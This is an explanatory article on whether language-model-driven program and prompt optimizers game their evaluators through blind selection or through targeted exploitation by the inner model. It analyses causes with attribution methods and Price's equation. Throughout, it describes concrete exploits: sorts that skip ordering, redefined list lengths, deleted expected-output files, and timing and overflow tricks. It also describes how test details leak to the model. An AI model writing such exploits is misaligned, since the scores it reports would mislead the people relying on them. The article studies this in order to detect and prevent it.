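# When an automated optimizer games its metric: the search process or the model inside it?

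## How an optimizer with a language model inside it works

An automated optimizer is a computer program that looks for a better version of something by trial and error. It produces variants, scores each one, and builds the next variants from those that scored well. Genetic programming has applied this method to code for decades, mostly by making random changes. Since about 2023, a growing number of optimizers have instead used a large language model, which can rewrite part of a program in ways that partly reflect what the code is for.

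The method works well enough that people now use it on hard problems. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that their system at Google DeepMind found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. But the score an optimizer improves only stands in for what its owner wants, and sometimes it rises because the optimizer has found a weakness in the scoring. The cause could be the search, which keeps whatever scores well regardless of why, the language model, which may know enough about the scoring to aim at its weak points, or both together.

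A *candidate* is a program, prompt or agent design to be scored. The *evaluator* is whatever scores it, such as a set of tests, a simulator, a benchmark or sometimes another language model acting as judge. The *outer search* is the loop that collects candidates, scores them, keeps some and collects more. The *inner model* is the language model that writes or edits candidates inside that loop.

### One turn of the loop

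OpenEvolve, Asankhaya Sharma's open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, is a convenient example because its code and settings are public. The launch post, Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes how it worked on a geometry problem from the AlphaEvolve paper, which is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square, without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii.

In *ThetaEvolve*, a system that builds on OpenEvolve, a person first prepares an evaluator, a seed program, and a written description of the problem with hints about promising directions. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) say the evaluator must be "unhackable". Comment markers in the seed program show which region the inner model may change. The seed program can be poor; in the circle problem, it put one circle in the middle and two rings of circles around it, for a sum of radii of about 1.87.

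Each turn starts from an archive of programs that the evaluator has already scored. OpenEvolve draws one program from it as the parent, the version to improve, and a few others to show alongside it. The example configuration in OpenEvolve's README puts three top-scoring programs and two deliberately different ones into the prompt. The inner model receives the task description, the parent, the other programs, their scores, and instructions for formatting the answer. Several models may take turns as the inner model. Google DeepMind (2025) uses its fast Gemini Flash model in AlphaEvolve for breadth of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for depth.

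Instead of rewriting the whole program, the inner model usually returns some reasoning and then one or more diffs. Each diff quotes a passage of the parent program and gives its replacement. A parser applies the diffs to produce a new candidate, called the child.

The optimizer then scores the children, often in stages, because a full evaluation can be slow and many children are broken. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory when a text gets long. Their evaluator first checked that a candidate would import. It then ran the candidate on a small slice of a benchmark (2 percent in the main run) and, if the candidate cleared a threshold, on a larger slice (5 percent). The final score was a quarter of the first result plus three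 quarters of the second.

Whether a program survives in OpenEvolve depends on more than its score. OpenEvolve splits its archive into islands, separate populations that evolve mostly on their own, and a child joins its parent's island. Each island has a grid whose cells stand for features such as code length or how unusual the program is. According to Wang and colleagues, a child that lands in an empty cell stays, but one that lands in an occupied cell has to beat the occupant's score. When the whole archive exceeds its size limit, OpenEvolve deletes the lowest-scoring programs. It occasionally copies a few top programs to neighbouring islands, where they compete under the same rules.

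These rules are meant to stop one early success from taking over. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with a plain ranking by score, on the circle problem with a small model, the average result fell from 2.35 to 2.05. The size of the effect is uncertain because that was three runs on one task, but every run with the plain ranking scored below every run without it. The rules include no check on how a candidate got its score, so one that games the evaluator stays if it has the best score in its cell, and it can become a parent and spread to other islands.

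In the circle problem, the sum reached about 2.18 by generation 10 and 2.32 by generation 100. When progress stalled, Sharma started a second phase with a revised prompt that suggested optimization techniques. A candidate then used a standard numerical optimization routine instead of placing circles by hand, and the sum ended at 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

Most turns go into branches that contribute nothing to the final best program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 turns each, across four systems of this type. The chain of parents from the final best program back to the seed had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems.

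### What people optimize this way

The largest family of these optimizers evolves programs. It began with FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind that evolved single functions, and AlphaEvolve extended the idea to whole files. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve as a service. According to its *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the archive and the component that builds prompts, and the customer writes the evaluator. Recent uses range from pure mathematics, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), to encryption code for Google's chips, in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Among the open alternatives, OpenEvolve is still in active development, with a new release in September 2026. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* aims to use far fewer candidates. *CodeEvolve* (2025)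 matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Unlike these systems, ThetaEvolve can train the inner model on the scores while the search is running.

In a second family, the candidate is a prompt, meaning written instructions for a language model, and the evaluator measures how well a model does on some tasks when it follows them. *GEPA* (2025) is the leading example of a prompt optimizer that reads written feedback. A language model reflects in words on earlier attempts and draws general rules from them, which shape the next prompt. The argument for this design is that ordinary reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to one number, while a written account of a failure carries much more information. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6 percent on average while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. A richer account of a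 failure can also reveal more about how the grading works. This family overlaps with program evolution, since Pelleriti and colleagues ran GEPA on code and OpenEvolve's README includes an example that evolves prompts.

The newest family searches over agent designs. An agent here is a language model plus the scaffolding that lets it act, which includes prompts, tools, and the code that decides what happens next. The candidate is the scaffolding, and the evaluator is typically a benchmark of tasks. One example is Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine, which Envisioning, a technology reference site, describes as using an evolutionary archive to search over self-modifying agents. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* also mentions "agent harness tuning" as a use of AlphaEvolve. When an agent rewrites its own scaffolding, the inner model and the candidate are harder to tell apart, because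 the agent being tested also writes the next version.

### Exploits and held-out evaluation

Suppose the task is to write a fast sorting program. The evaluator times each candidate on some lists and gives faster ones higher scores, but nobody thought to make it check that the output is in order. Sooner or later, a candidate returns its input unchanged and gets the top score because it takes almost no time.

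An *exploit* is a candidate, or a feature of one, that raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The definition does not depend on intent, so a typo and a deliberate trick both count if they have the same effect on the score.

Adding a correctness test helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. The OpenEvolve README demonstrates its interface with bubble sort, which makes repeated passes along a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The example is only meant to show the syntax, and one pass is enough to sort both of its test lists, [3, 1, 2] and [5, 2, 8]. A candidate that deletes the outer loop would therefore pass every test and run faster, but it would return [2, 1, 3] for [3, 2, 1]. Unlike the program that returns its input, this one looks like a legitimate optimization, and a hurried programmer might make the same mistake.

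The usual way to catch such a candidate is *held-out evaluation*, which means scoring it on data or tests that played no part in the search. The list [3, 2, 1] would be enough here. People often use "held-out" more loosely. Poudel and colleagues describe the second stage of their evaluator as held-out, but its score decides which programs the archive keeps, so the search is optimizing against it. The search also optimizes against validation data that an AlphaEvolve customer puts inside the evaluator.

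Pelleriti and colleagues examined runs on programming-contest problems in which the search had seen only the public tests, and rescored each successive best program on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

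Held-out tests don't catch every exploit, though. Fresh lists expose the one-pass sort because its trick depends on which lists the evaluator used. But if the held-out evaluator also measures only time, it won't catch the program that returns its input.

### Four routes from the evaluator to the candidate

A candidate can fit an evaluator's flaws only if information about the evaluator influences the candidate. This can happen in four ways, and most real systems allow several of them.

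1. Selection on scores. The inner model may know nothing about the tests. It proposes a child without the outer loop for no particular reason, the score goes up, and the archive keeps the child. Fine-grained scores make this route more efficient. Google Cloud advises customers to give partial credit, so that a program passing four of five tests scores 0.8, because the search climbs faster when it can tell near misses from complete failures.

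2. Feedback in the prompt. The thinnest kind is the parent's numerical score. Many systems add text. OpenEvolve's evaluator can return error messages, profiling data or a language model's comments, and OpenEvolve pastes them into the next prompt. AlphaEvolve does the same with what Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* calls insights. Such text is there to help the inner model fix bugs. But a message like "expected [1, 2, 3], got [3, 1, 2]" also gives away a test case.

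3. Readable evaluator code or data. Sometimes the inner model can simply look. For one mathematical problem Wang and colleagues, adapting a prompt that the AlphaEvolve team had released, include the full source code of the scoring function, with a note that the program cannot modify it. There is a good reason to do this, since the code is the most exact statement of the task. It is an equally exact statement of any mistake in the scoring. Test data can leak in the same way, through the prompt or through a file that the candidate is able to open when it runs.

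4. What the inner model learned in training. A model that has read a great deal of code has seen many test suites for sorting functions, and could guess that the lists will be few and short without being shown any of them. It may also have met a public benchmark, or discussions of its weaknesses, before the search began. Google Cloud relies on the benign side of this when it tells customers to leave out documentation for common software libraries because the model already knows them.

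*Evaluator access* is what the inner model can see of the evaluator during a run: nothing, a score, written feedback, its data or its source code. A designer can close the feedback and reading routes by removing all access. The selection route stays open as long as the search uses scores, and the model still has whatever it learned in training. Training during the search, as in ThetaEvolve, links selection to what the model learns, because each score then changes the inner model as well as the archive. Wang and colleagues penalize children that duplicate any earlier program, partly because the model might otherwise memorize past successes and repeat them.

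## The two explanations, and what it means to attribute an exploit to one part

An exploit can get into the archive even if the inner model knows nothing about the evaluator. The two explanations of exploits differ on whether the model's knowledge matters.

*Blind selection* is the explanation that exploits arise by accident and spread because they score well. The word "blind" comes from biology, where mutations occur regardless of whether they will help. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) contrasts the blind selection typical of genes with culture, where intelligent agents often do some of the selecting and designing. Rainbow Teaming, a system that evolves prompts to make a language model misbehave, seems to have found its exploits blindly at first. Its co-developer Mikayel Samvelyan, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), recalled that the mutations produced text so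 odd that the evaluator mistook safe answers for unsafe ones, and the search then favoured those prompts.

In *targeted exploitation*, the inner model uses its knowledge of the evaluator to write the exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, leans toward this explanation. It calls the system's exploits "particularly ingenious" because a language model writes the mutations. One user described an exploit that created a new kind of list with a redefined length, which seems unlikely to be accidental. But ingenuity is weak evidence that the model targeted the evaluator, since natural selection also produces ingenious results without a designer.

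### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ on the *proposal rate*, which is the probability that a new candidate contains a given exploit, before any selection. This rate depends on what information the inner model can get about the evaluator if targeted exploitation is right, but not if blind selection is right. An experimenter can make three changes to a system to test which explanation is closer to the truth.

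| Change | Blind selection predicts | Targeted exploitation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a more capable inner model | Little change, or fewer exploits if the better model makes fewer mistakes | More exploits, if the weaker model could not work out the flaw |
| Cut the number of candidates | Rare exploits become rarer, roughly in proportion | Exploits still appear, often among the first candidates |
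| Hide the evaluator's code and feedback, but keep selecting on scores | No change | Fewer exploits, down to what the model can guess from training |

Swapping the model gives the least clear answer because so much changes at once. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer an effect of model size from different models' exploit rates, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. Comparing versions of the same model, such as before and after a particular kind of training, is cleaner. Even then, a stronger model could exploit the metric more or less often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites work arguing that an agent's choice to exploit depends on how complex the exploit is compared with the honest solution. A strong model might find it easier to sort a list than to cheat, so a drop in exploits would fit either explanation. A rise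 is more informative but not decisive, because a strong model also writes more programs that run, and an accidental exploit scores nothing if the program crashes.

The budget test measures the proposal rate but gives little evidence about what causes it. If exploits still appear after a large cut in the number of candidates, the rate must be high, but some accidental exploits, such as the one-pass bubble sort, may be common too.

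Hiding the evaluator comes closest to testing the disagreement between the two explanations. If the exploits disappear, that is evidence against pure blind selection, unless the model has become worse at writing working programs without the feedback. If they persist, the model may still have guessed the tests or inferred them from scores in its prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports on exploits state, among other things, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. Readers can't apply the table without the first two.

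### Mixed cases

Suppose the inner model tries to speed up the sorting program by returning early when a list is already in order. It accidentally gets the check wrong, so the program returns every list unchanged and receives the top score. On the next turn, the prompt includes this program among the best so far. A capable model can work out why it is fast and deliberately add the same shortcut to new programs whose parents sort correctly.

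Each explanation is right about part of such a run. How long the first copy takes to appear depends on the number of candidates, as blind selection predicts. After that, the model proposes the exploit much more often, and how much more depends on how well it reads code, as targeted exploitation predicts. An experimenter who only counts exploits at the end will learn that both the budget and the model matter, but not why. It would be better to track the proposal rate through the run and compare children whose prompts contained the exploit with children whose prompts didn't.

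That comparison has a weakness too. Language models imitate what is in their prompts, so a model that sees a high-scoring program may copy its shortcut for the same reason it copies the variable names. A jump in the proposal rate shows that the prompt mattered, but not that the model understood the flaw.

Some systems have no clear boundary between search and model. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReASearch, a single agent with tools for editing, testing and keeping notes. Its language model decides which candidate to branch from, what to evaluate and how to use the budget. In one run on command-line tasks, its fourth prompt scored 3 points below its third. The agent worked out which change was responsible, returned to the third prompt, added back one sentence, and got the best result of the run. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it submitted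 a prompt it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0 percent on the test set, against 49.3 percent for the prompt with the best validation score.

The model's reasoning, rather than an archive rule, selected that prompt, so an experimenter can't remove the search without changing the model. *EvoX* (2026) is an intermediate case, with a separate search strategy that the system revises during the run. Two of the three tests in the table still work on ReASearch because the budget and the evaluator remain outside the agent. Li and colleagues already restrict evaluator access, since their agent receives only an overall validation score and can't open the validation logs.

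### Introduction, spread and representation

Asking whether the search or the model "caused" an exploit combines at least three questions: what introduced the exploit, what spread it, and whether anything in the system represented it as an exploit.

An exploit is introduced when it first appears in a candidate. The inner model writes nearly all the new code in these systems, so it introduces nearly every exploit. That isn't enough to attribute an exploit to the model rather than the search process, because attribution depends on why the model wrote the code.

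Once a hack appears, the search can spread it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents until the rest of the search is useless. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent inspect every candidate that passes evaluation and bars flagged candidates from becoming parents. This limits spread but doesn't change the inner model's tendency to write exploits. If new hacks kept appearing at the same rate in Vesper, copying from earlier hacks could not be the reason.

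Representation concerns whether anything in the system distinguished raising the score from doing the task. Evidence of that distinction might be a comment in the code or a sentence in the model's reasoning before a diff. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, draw a similar line for models in training. Optimization pressure alone can make answers longer if the evaluator overrates long answers. A model goes a step further when it treats the evaluator as an object that is separate from the task and that it can manipulate.

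The three answers can differ. A model may write the one-pass sort because it believes that one pass is enough. Its reading of other people's code makes that mistake likely, so the mutation is far from random, but no part of the system represents the program as an exploit. This case belongs with blind selection, at a high proposal rate, rather than with targeted exploitation, because the model used no knowledge of the evaluator. In the opposite case, a model notes in its reasoning that nobody checks the order of the output, writes a program that exploits this, and makes a syntax error. The program crashes and leaves no descendants. Anyone who studies only the final programs will miss this attempt, although it is the clearest evidence of targeting in the run.

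### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) gives a more general account of the difference between finding something by trying options and finding it by aiming. A selection process, such as natural selection, produces an option, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again, and only the final output matters. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path, so it has to steer using its sensor readings.

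The outer search in OpenEvolve is a selection process. A single call to the inner model is more like control, because the model has to make one child as good as it can from what is in the prompt. Demski expected such combinations. He wrote that a powerful search has some "smarts" about what to try next, and that these are the kind a controller has, because each evaluation uses up resources.

Demski also considered what happens as evaluation takes more time or compute. In the limit, the system gets only one attempt and must choose it using any information it has about the objective, "like its source code". An inner model that reads the scoring code and games it on the first attempt is in this position. At the other extreme, evaluation is so fast that the system can check every option and needs no skill. This suggests that targeted exploitation should matter more with slow evaluators and readable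 scoring code, and blind selection more where an optimizer can test huge numbers of candidates. That is an extrapolation from his argument, and he did not test it.

A system can steer towards a target without representing it. Demski's example is the thermostat. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but one can imagine a device that corrects the temperature without storing a target. Similarly, an inner model might move towards an exploit because each round of feedback pushes it a little further, without representing the result as a trick.

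Demski did not think he had a precise definition. He tried defining selection by its perfect feedback, then by the fact that only the end result counts, but found counterexamples to both. He ended "somewhat confused" and suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system, so the same system could be both. ReASearch fits that reading well. It tries many prompts and submits one, like a selection process, but each test uses part of a fixed budget, so choosing the next test is a control problem.

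### Attribution by counterfactual

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that an agent's benchmark score measures what the model and the software around it achieve together, so crediting one component requires a more specific comparison. This applies equally to optimizers. The usual comparison is counterfactual, which means replacing one part, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how the result changes.

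With two parts there are four combinations. The numbers below are invented percentages of runs whose final program contains an exploit. "No search" means that the inner model writes one program and stops.

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 10% |
| Capable model | 5% | 60% |

Adding search to the weak model raises the exploit rate by 10 percentage points. Replacing the weak model with the capable one, without search, raises it by 5. If the two effects added up, the combination would produce exploits in 15 percent of runs. It produces them in 60 percent, so the other 45 points come from the interaction between search and the capable model.

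Removing the search from the full system lowers the rate from 60 percent to 5, a drop of 55 points. Putting the weak model back lowers it from 60 percent to 10, a drop of 50. The two drops add up to 105 points, more than the 60 to be explained, because each includes the whole interaction between the search and the model. Each drop is still a correct answer to the practical question of what would happen if somebody changed that part.

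People who want shares that add up to 60 often use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is a contributor's average marginal contribution over all possible orderings. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) gives this standard definition and applies it to errors in loan-loss forecasts. Search adds 10 points if it comes first and 55 if it comes second, for an average of 32.5. The model adds 5 or 50, for an average of 27.5. With two parts, each gets its solo effect plus half of the interaction.

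The halving is a convention that follows from a few reasonable conditions, including symmetry, which gives equal credit to contributors that play equivalent roles. That is a sensible rule for dividing a payment, but nothing in the loop divides the 45 points. Shapley values can also hide how much a part contributes alone. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) used them to credit gains from reinforcement learning to four roles within a search agent. In one model, the reasoning role gained 0.1 points on its own and had a Shapley value of 10.3, nearly all of it from interactions. In another model, the same role gained 18.8 points on its own and had a value of 20.6.

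*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in medical benchmark scores among models, harnesses (the scaffolding around the models), and the interaction between the two. It also defines a "harness share" that includes the whole interaction. One could just as well define a model share that includes it, and the two shares would overlap.

Even the size of the interaction depends on whether one expects the effects of search and model capability to add or multiply. Suppose the weak model without search had produced exploits in 1 percent of runs instead of none. If the effects add, the interaction is 46 points. But search multiplies the weak model's rate by 10, and the capable model multiplies the rate without search by 5, so if the effects multiply, the combination should reach 50 percent, which leaves only 10 points unexplained. Multiplication is arguably the more natural assumption, since a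 final program contains an exploit only if something introduces it and something then preserves it.

A large interaction also doesn't show that the model learned anything from the loop. Even without learning, eighteen independent attempts with a 5 percent chance each would produce at least one exploit about 60 percent of the time, and a loop that kept every exploit would end with one just as often.

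The choice of "no search" condition therefore matters. Comparing one program with a long search changes the number of attempts as well as the method. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) avoided this in a study of equation discovery by giving every method 100 calls to the same model per problem. One method showed the model earlier winners, and another asked for a fresh proposal each time. Typical errors on new data were nearly the same (0.045 with earlier winners, 0.049 without), and each method solved 16 of 75 cases. The study measured performance, not exploits, so the result may not carry over, but the design does. Picking the best of 100 fresh proposals is still a round of selection, though, so a full experiment would need three conditions: one attempt, many independent attempts, and many attempts that build on each other.

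### Selection and transmission inside a run

The two-by-two compares whole runs. An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution can also describe what happens within a run. It splits the change in a population's average into two parts (Gardner, 2020, *Price's equation made clear*).

Give each program $i$ in the current generation a value $z_i$, which is 1 if it contains the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w_i$ be the number of offspring it leaves, divided by the average number. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the average value among its offspring minus its own value. Then the change in the share of programs with the exploit is

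$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i \, \Delta z_i)$$

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if programs with the exploit leave more offspring than programs without it. The other term, transmission, covers offspring that differ from their parents. Each parent counts in proportion to its offspring, so the new average is $\mathrm{E}(w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i))$. Subtracting the old average $\mathrm{E}(z_i)$ leaves the two terms, since the average of $w_i$ is 1.

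Suppose one program in a population of 100 contains an exploit. It leaves 5 offspring, all of which keep the exploit. The other 99 programs leave 1 each, for 104 offspring in total. The inner model also writes the exploit into 1 percent of the offspring of clean parents, which is 0.99 programs on average. The share with the exploit rises from 1 percent to 5.99 out of 104, or about 5.8 percent. Selection contributes about 3.8 percentage points of the increase and transmission about 0.95.

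If the rates stay the same, selection adds about 17.6 points in the next generation and transmission about 0.8. Selection's larger contribution isn't enough to show that it is responsible for the exploit. If the example had started with 100 clean programs, the selection term would have been zero, because selection can't favour a feature that no program has. Transmission would have produced the entire first increase of 1 point.

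The equation does not identify who wrote the first copy of the exploit, or why. In the example, the exploit is already there when the calculation starts. The transmission term would be the same whether the 1 percent rate of new copies came from typos or from a model that had read the scoring code. Gardner points out that the equation is an identity, true by definition, and that "transmission" collects every change that isn't selection. So the selection and transmission terms do not measure blind selection and targeted exploitation, respectively.

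The split also depends on which programs the analyst treats as parents. When a child copies an exploit from another program in its prompt, the new copy counts toward transmission if the analyst treats only the official parent as a parent. Part of it counts toward selection if the analyst treats every program in the prompt as a partial parent.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated a similar problem with songs. In all three versions of the simulation, 1,000 singers each learned from five singers in the generation before, and the songs became simpler over 20 generations. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs, but their forgetting outweighed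 the preference. The three trends looked almost identical. Genes mostly avoid this ambiguity because copying errors have no consistent direction. An inner model that rewrites the programs in its prompt is probably more like a singer, so a rising share of exploits doesn't by itself show that selection is causing the rise.

Researchers debate whether the terms have any causal meaning. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes work that connects partitions like this one to counterfactual interventions. *Beyond formal equivalence* (2026) warns that separating two components mathematically doesn't establish two distinct causal processes. The warning seems right for program search, where the inner model reads earlier winners, and this can affect both terms.

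Applying the equation to exploits in program search is only an illustration here, and no published study seems to have done it. The closest recent use is *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), which applies it to reinforcement learning. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt and a reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The selection term closely tracked the rise in following suggestions. The transmission term was zero by construction, because whether a given answer follows the suggestion doesn't depend on which version of the model produces it. An analysis of program search has to keep that term, because the inner model rewrites programs as it passes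 them on.

Researchers have also applied Price's equation to older evolutionary algorithms, which contain no language model. In *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004) used separate terms for mutation and for crossover, which combines two parents. On a standard test problem, crossover's effects varied widely from child to child, and the search advanced through the few exceptional children it produced. But the average effects of both mutation and crossover were near zero, so selection seemed responsible for all the progress. The same researchers noted in *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* that the equation tracks averages, while people who run these algorithms usually want the best individual.

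The first copy of an exploit is an extreme case of an exceptional child. In a population of 1,000 programs, it changes the average by a tenth of a percentage point, whether the model found it by accident or planned it. Telling which happened requires reading the prompt the model received for that candidate and the reasoning it wrote.

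## How far selection alone can go

Often nobody has kept the reasoning an inner model wrote before a diff, so the evidence is the exploit and the number of candidates the search tried before finding it. To weigh that evidence, it helps to know what a search could have found if no part of it understood the evaluator.

People use "overfitting" for two different things that such a search can do. It can pick a candidate that scored well by luck, because the evaluator is noisy and there were many candidates. It can also accidentally pick a candidate that benefits from a real flaw in the evaluator, such as a missing check. More test data reduces the effect of luck but often does nothing about a flaw.

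### Lucky scores

Suppose a search produces 1,000 prompts for a question-answering task, and every one of them would lead to the right answer 70 percent of the time in the long run. The evaluator scores each prompt on the same 200 questions. Assume that the questions one prompt gets wrong have nothing to do with the questions another gets wrong. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is

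$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. Most of the prompts will score between 64 and 76 percent, but the search keeps the best one, and the best of 1,000 is much luckier than a typical one. For $N$ independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is approximately

$$0.423\,a + 0.577\,b$$

Here $a$ is the value that one draw in $N$ exceeds on average, and $b$ is the value that one in $2.718N$ exceeds. For 1,000 prompts this gives about 3.25 standard errors, so the winner should score about 80 percent, or 10 points too high. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.65 points and the excess to about 2 points.

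The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. On 200 questions, a million prompts would raise it only from about 10 points to about 15.

The formula is familiar in finance, where people test many trading strategies on the same past prices. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which credits it to Bailey and López de Prado, used it to set a threshold for the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by how much the return varies. The study ran 545 trials with 139 days of test data, and the best of that many worthless strategies would be expected to reach a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26. None of the strategies in the study came close.

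Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If someone makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. The last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the values of 0.22 and 0.05 produced by a simulation error.

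This suggests that luck matters least early in a program search, when candidates differ a lot in quality, and most when progress has stalled and the leaders are nearly tied. A half-point gain late in a run deserves more suspicion than a ten-point gain at the start. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate towards what one expected before seeing it.

This kind of luck is fairly harmless. The winning prompt in the example is as good as any of the other 999, and the only harm is that its owner overestimates how good it is.

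### Why similar candidates reduce the luck

The 10-point excess depends on the prompts making unrelated mistakes. Candidates in a real search share ancestors and an inner model, so they tend to fail on the same questions. A test that happens to contain easy questions raises all their scores together. Only the questions on which two candidates differ can make one look better than the other.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often 66 image classifiers were right or wrong together on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. In an automated search over network designs, 20 randomly chosen candidates matched in this way on 97.5 percent of images on average. With that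 much similarity, the researchers' bound allows about ten times as many candidates for the same risk of a misleading score.

In the example with 1,000 prompts, two prompts with independent errors would match on 58 percent of the questions. If every pair matched on 95 percent instead, the expected excess would fall from about 10 points to about 3.5. *VST* (2026) applied the formula for independent trials to 852 trading portfolios from a search by AI agents and described the result as an upper bound because the portfolios were correlated.

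Replacing $N$ in the formula with a smaller "effective" number of candidates can understate the excess. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) defines one such number as $K^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared correlations among $K$ candidates. For 1,000 prompts that match on 95 percent of questions, the correlation between any two scores is about 0.88, so the effective number is about 1.3. Picking the best of 1.3 candidates would produce almost no excess, but the direct calculation gives 3.5 points.

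Similarity also doesn't protect a search that builds on its own lucky results. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and each child changes its parent's answer to one of the 200 test questions, chosen at random. A loop that keeps only improvements would climb from 70 to 90 percent in about 220 tries, even though no part of it understood the questions or the scoring. It wouldn't get better at any question outside the test.

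Real edits seldom change a single answer, so this is close to a worst case. Mania and colleagues give the general scaling for $k$ candidates and $n$ test items. The largest error grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the candidates are chosen in advance, but it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ if they are chosen in light of earlier scores. For 1,000 candidates and 50,000 items, ignoring constant factors, these errors are about 1 point and 14 points. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) argues that the right quantity for an adaptive search is how much information the search drew from the scores, which a designer can limit, rather than the number of trials.

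### Flaws found by accident

Now suppose the evaluator has a real flaw, and each new candidate has a small probability $p$ of containing a working exploit for it. If the candidates are independent, the probability of at least one hit in $N$ candidates is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If the model proposes a given exploit at a rate of $p$ per candidate, a search of 1,500 candidates has a 78 percent chance of finding it when $p$ is 0.001 and a 14 percent chance when $p$ is 0.0001. The search needs about $3/p$ candidates for a 95 percent chance, which is 3,000 in the first case and 30,000 in the second. Conversely, if a search of 1,500 candidates doesn't find the exploit, its proposal rate is probably below 0.002.

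The formula should be applied to the chance of finding any exploit, not just the one that turned up. If an evaluator has fifty separate flaws and a candidate has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting each, 1,500 candidates have a better than 99.9 percent chance of hitting at least one. Someone who considers only the odds of the exploit that was found may wrongly conclude that the model must have aimed at it. A similar problem arises when people run many searches and report only the odd results. A run of 100 candidates has only a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit with a rate of 0.001, but the chance that at least one of twenty such runs finds it is 86 percent.

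Older evolutionary systems contained no language model and still found many flaws in their metrics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from the people who ran them. GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving them, had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When another evaluator limited processor time, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

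In a third case, several broken programs got perfect scores after one candidate deleted the files that held the correct outputs. The evaluator gave full marks to every program when those files were missing. The formula assumes that candidates are independent, which was false here because one program's deletion changed the scores of the others.

The collection is a self-described "greatest hits" chosen from 90 submissions, so it can't be used to estimate how often blind search finds exploits. It does show what blind search can find, and two of its cases bear on how to recognize targeting. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the number in the simulator overflowed to zero, which the evaluator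 scored as a very gentle landing. An exploit that turns up among the first candidates is therefore not necessarily the work of a model that understood the evaluator, since it may just be easier to find than an honest solution.

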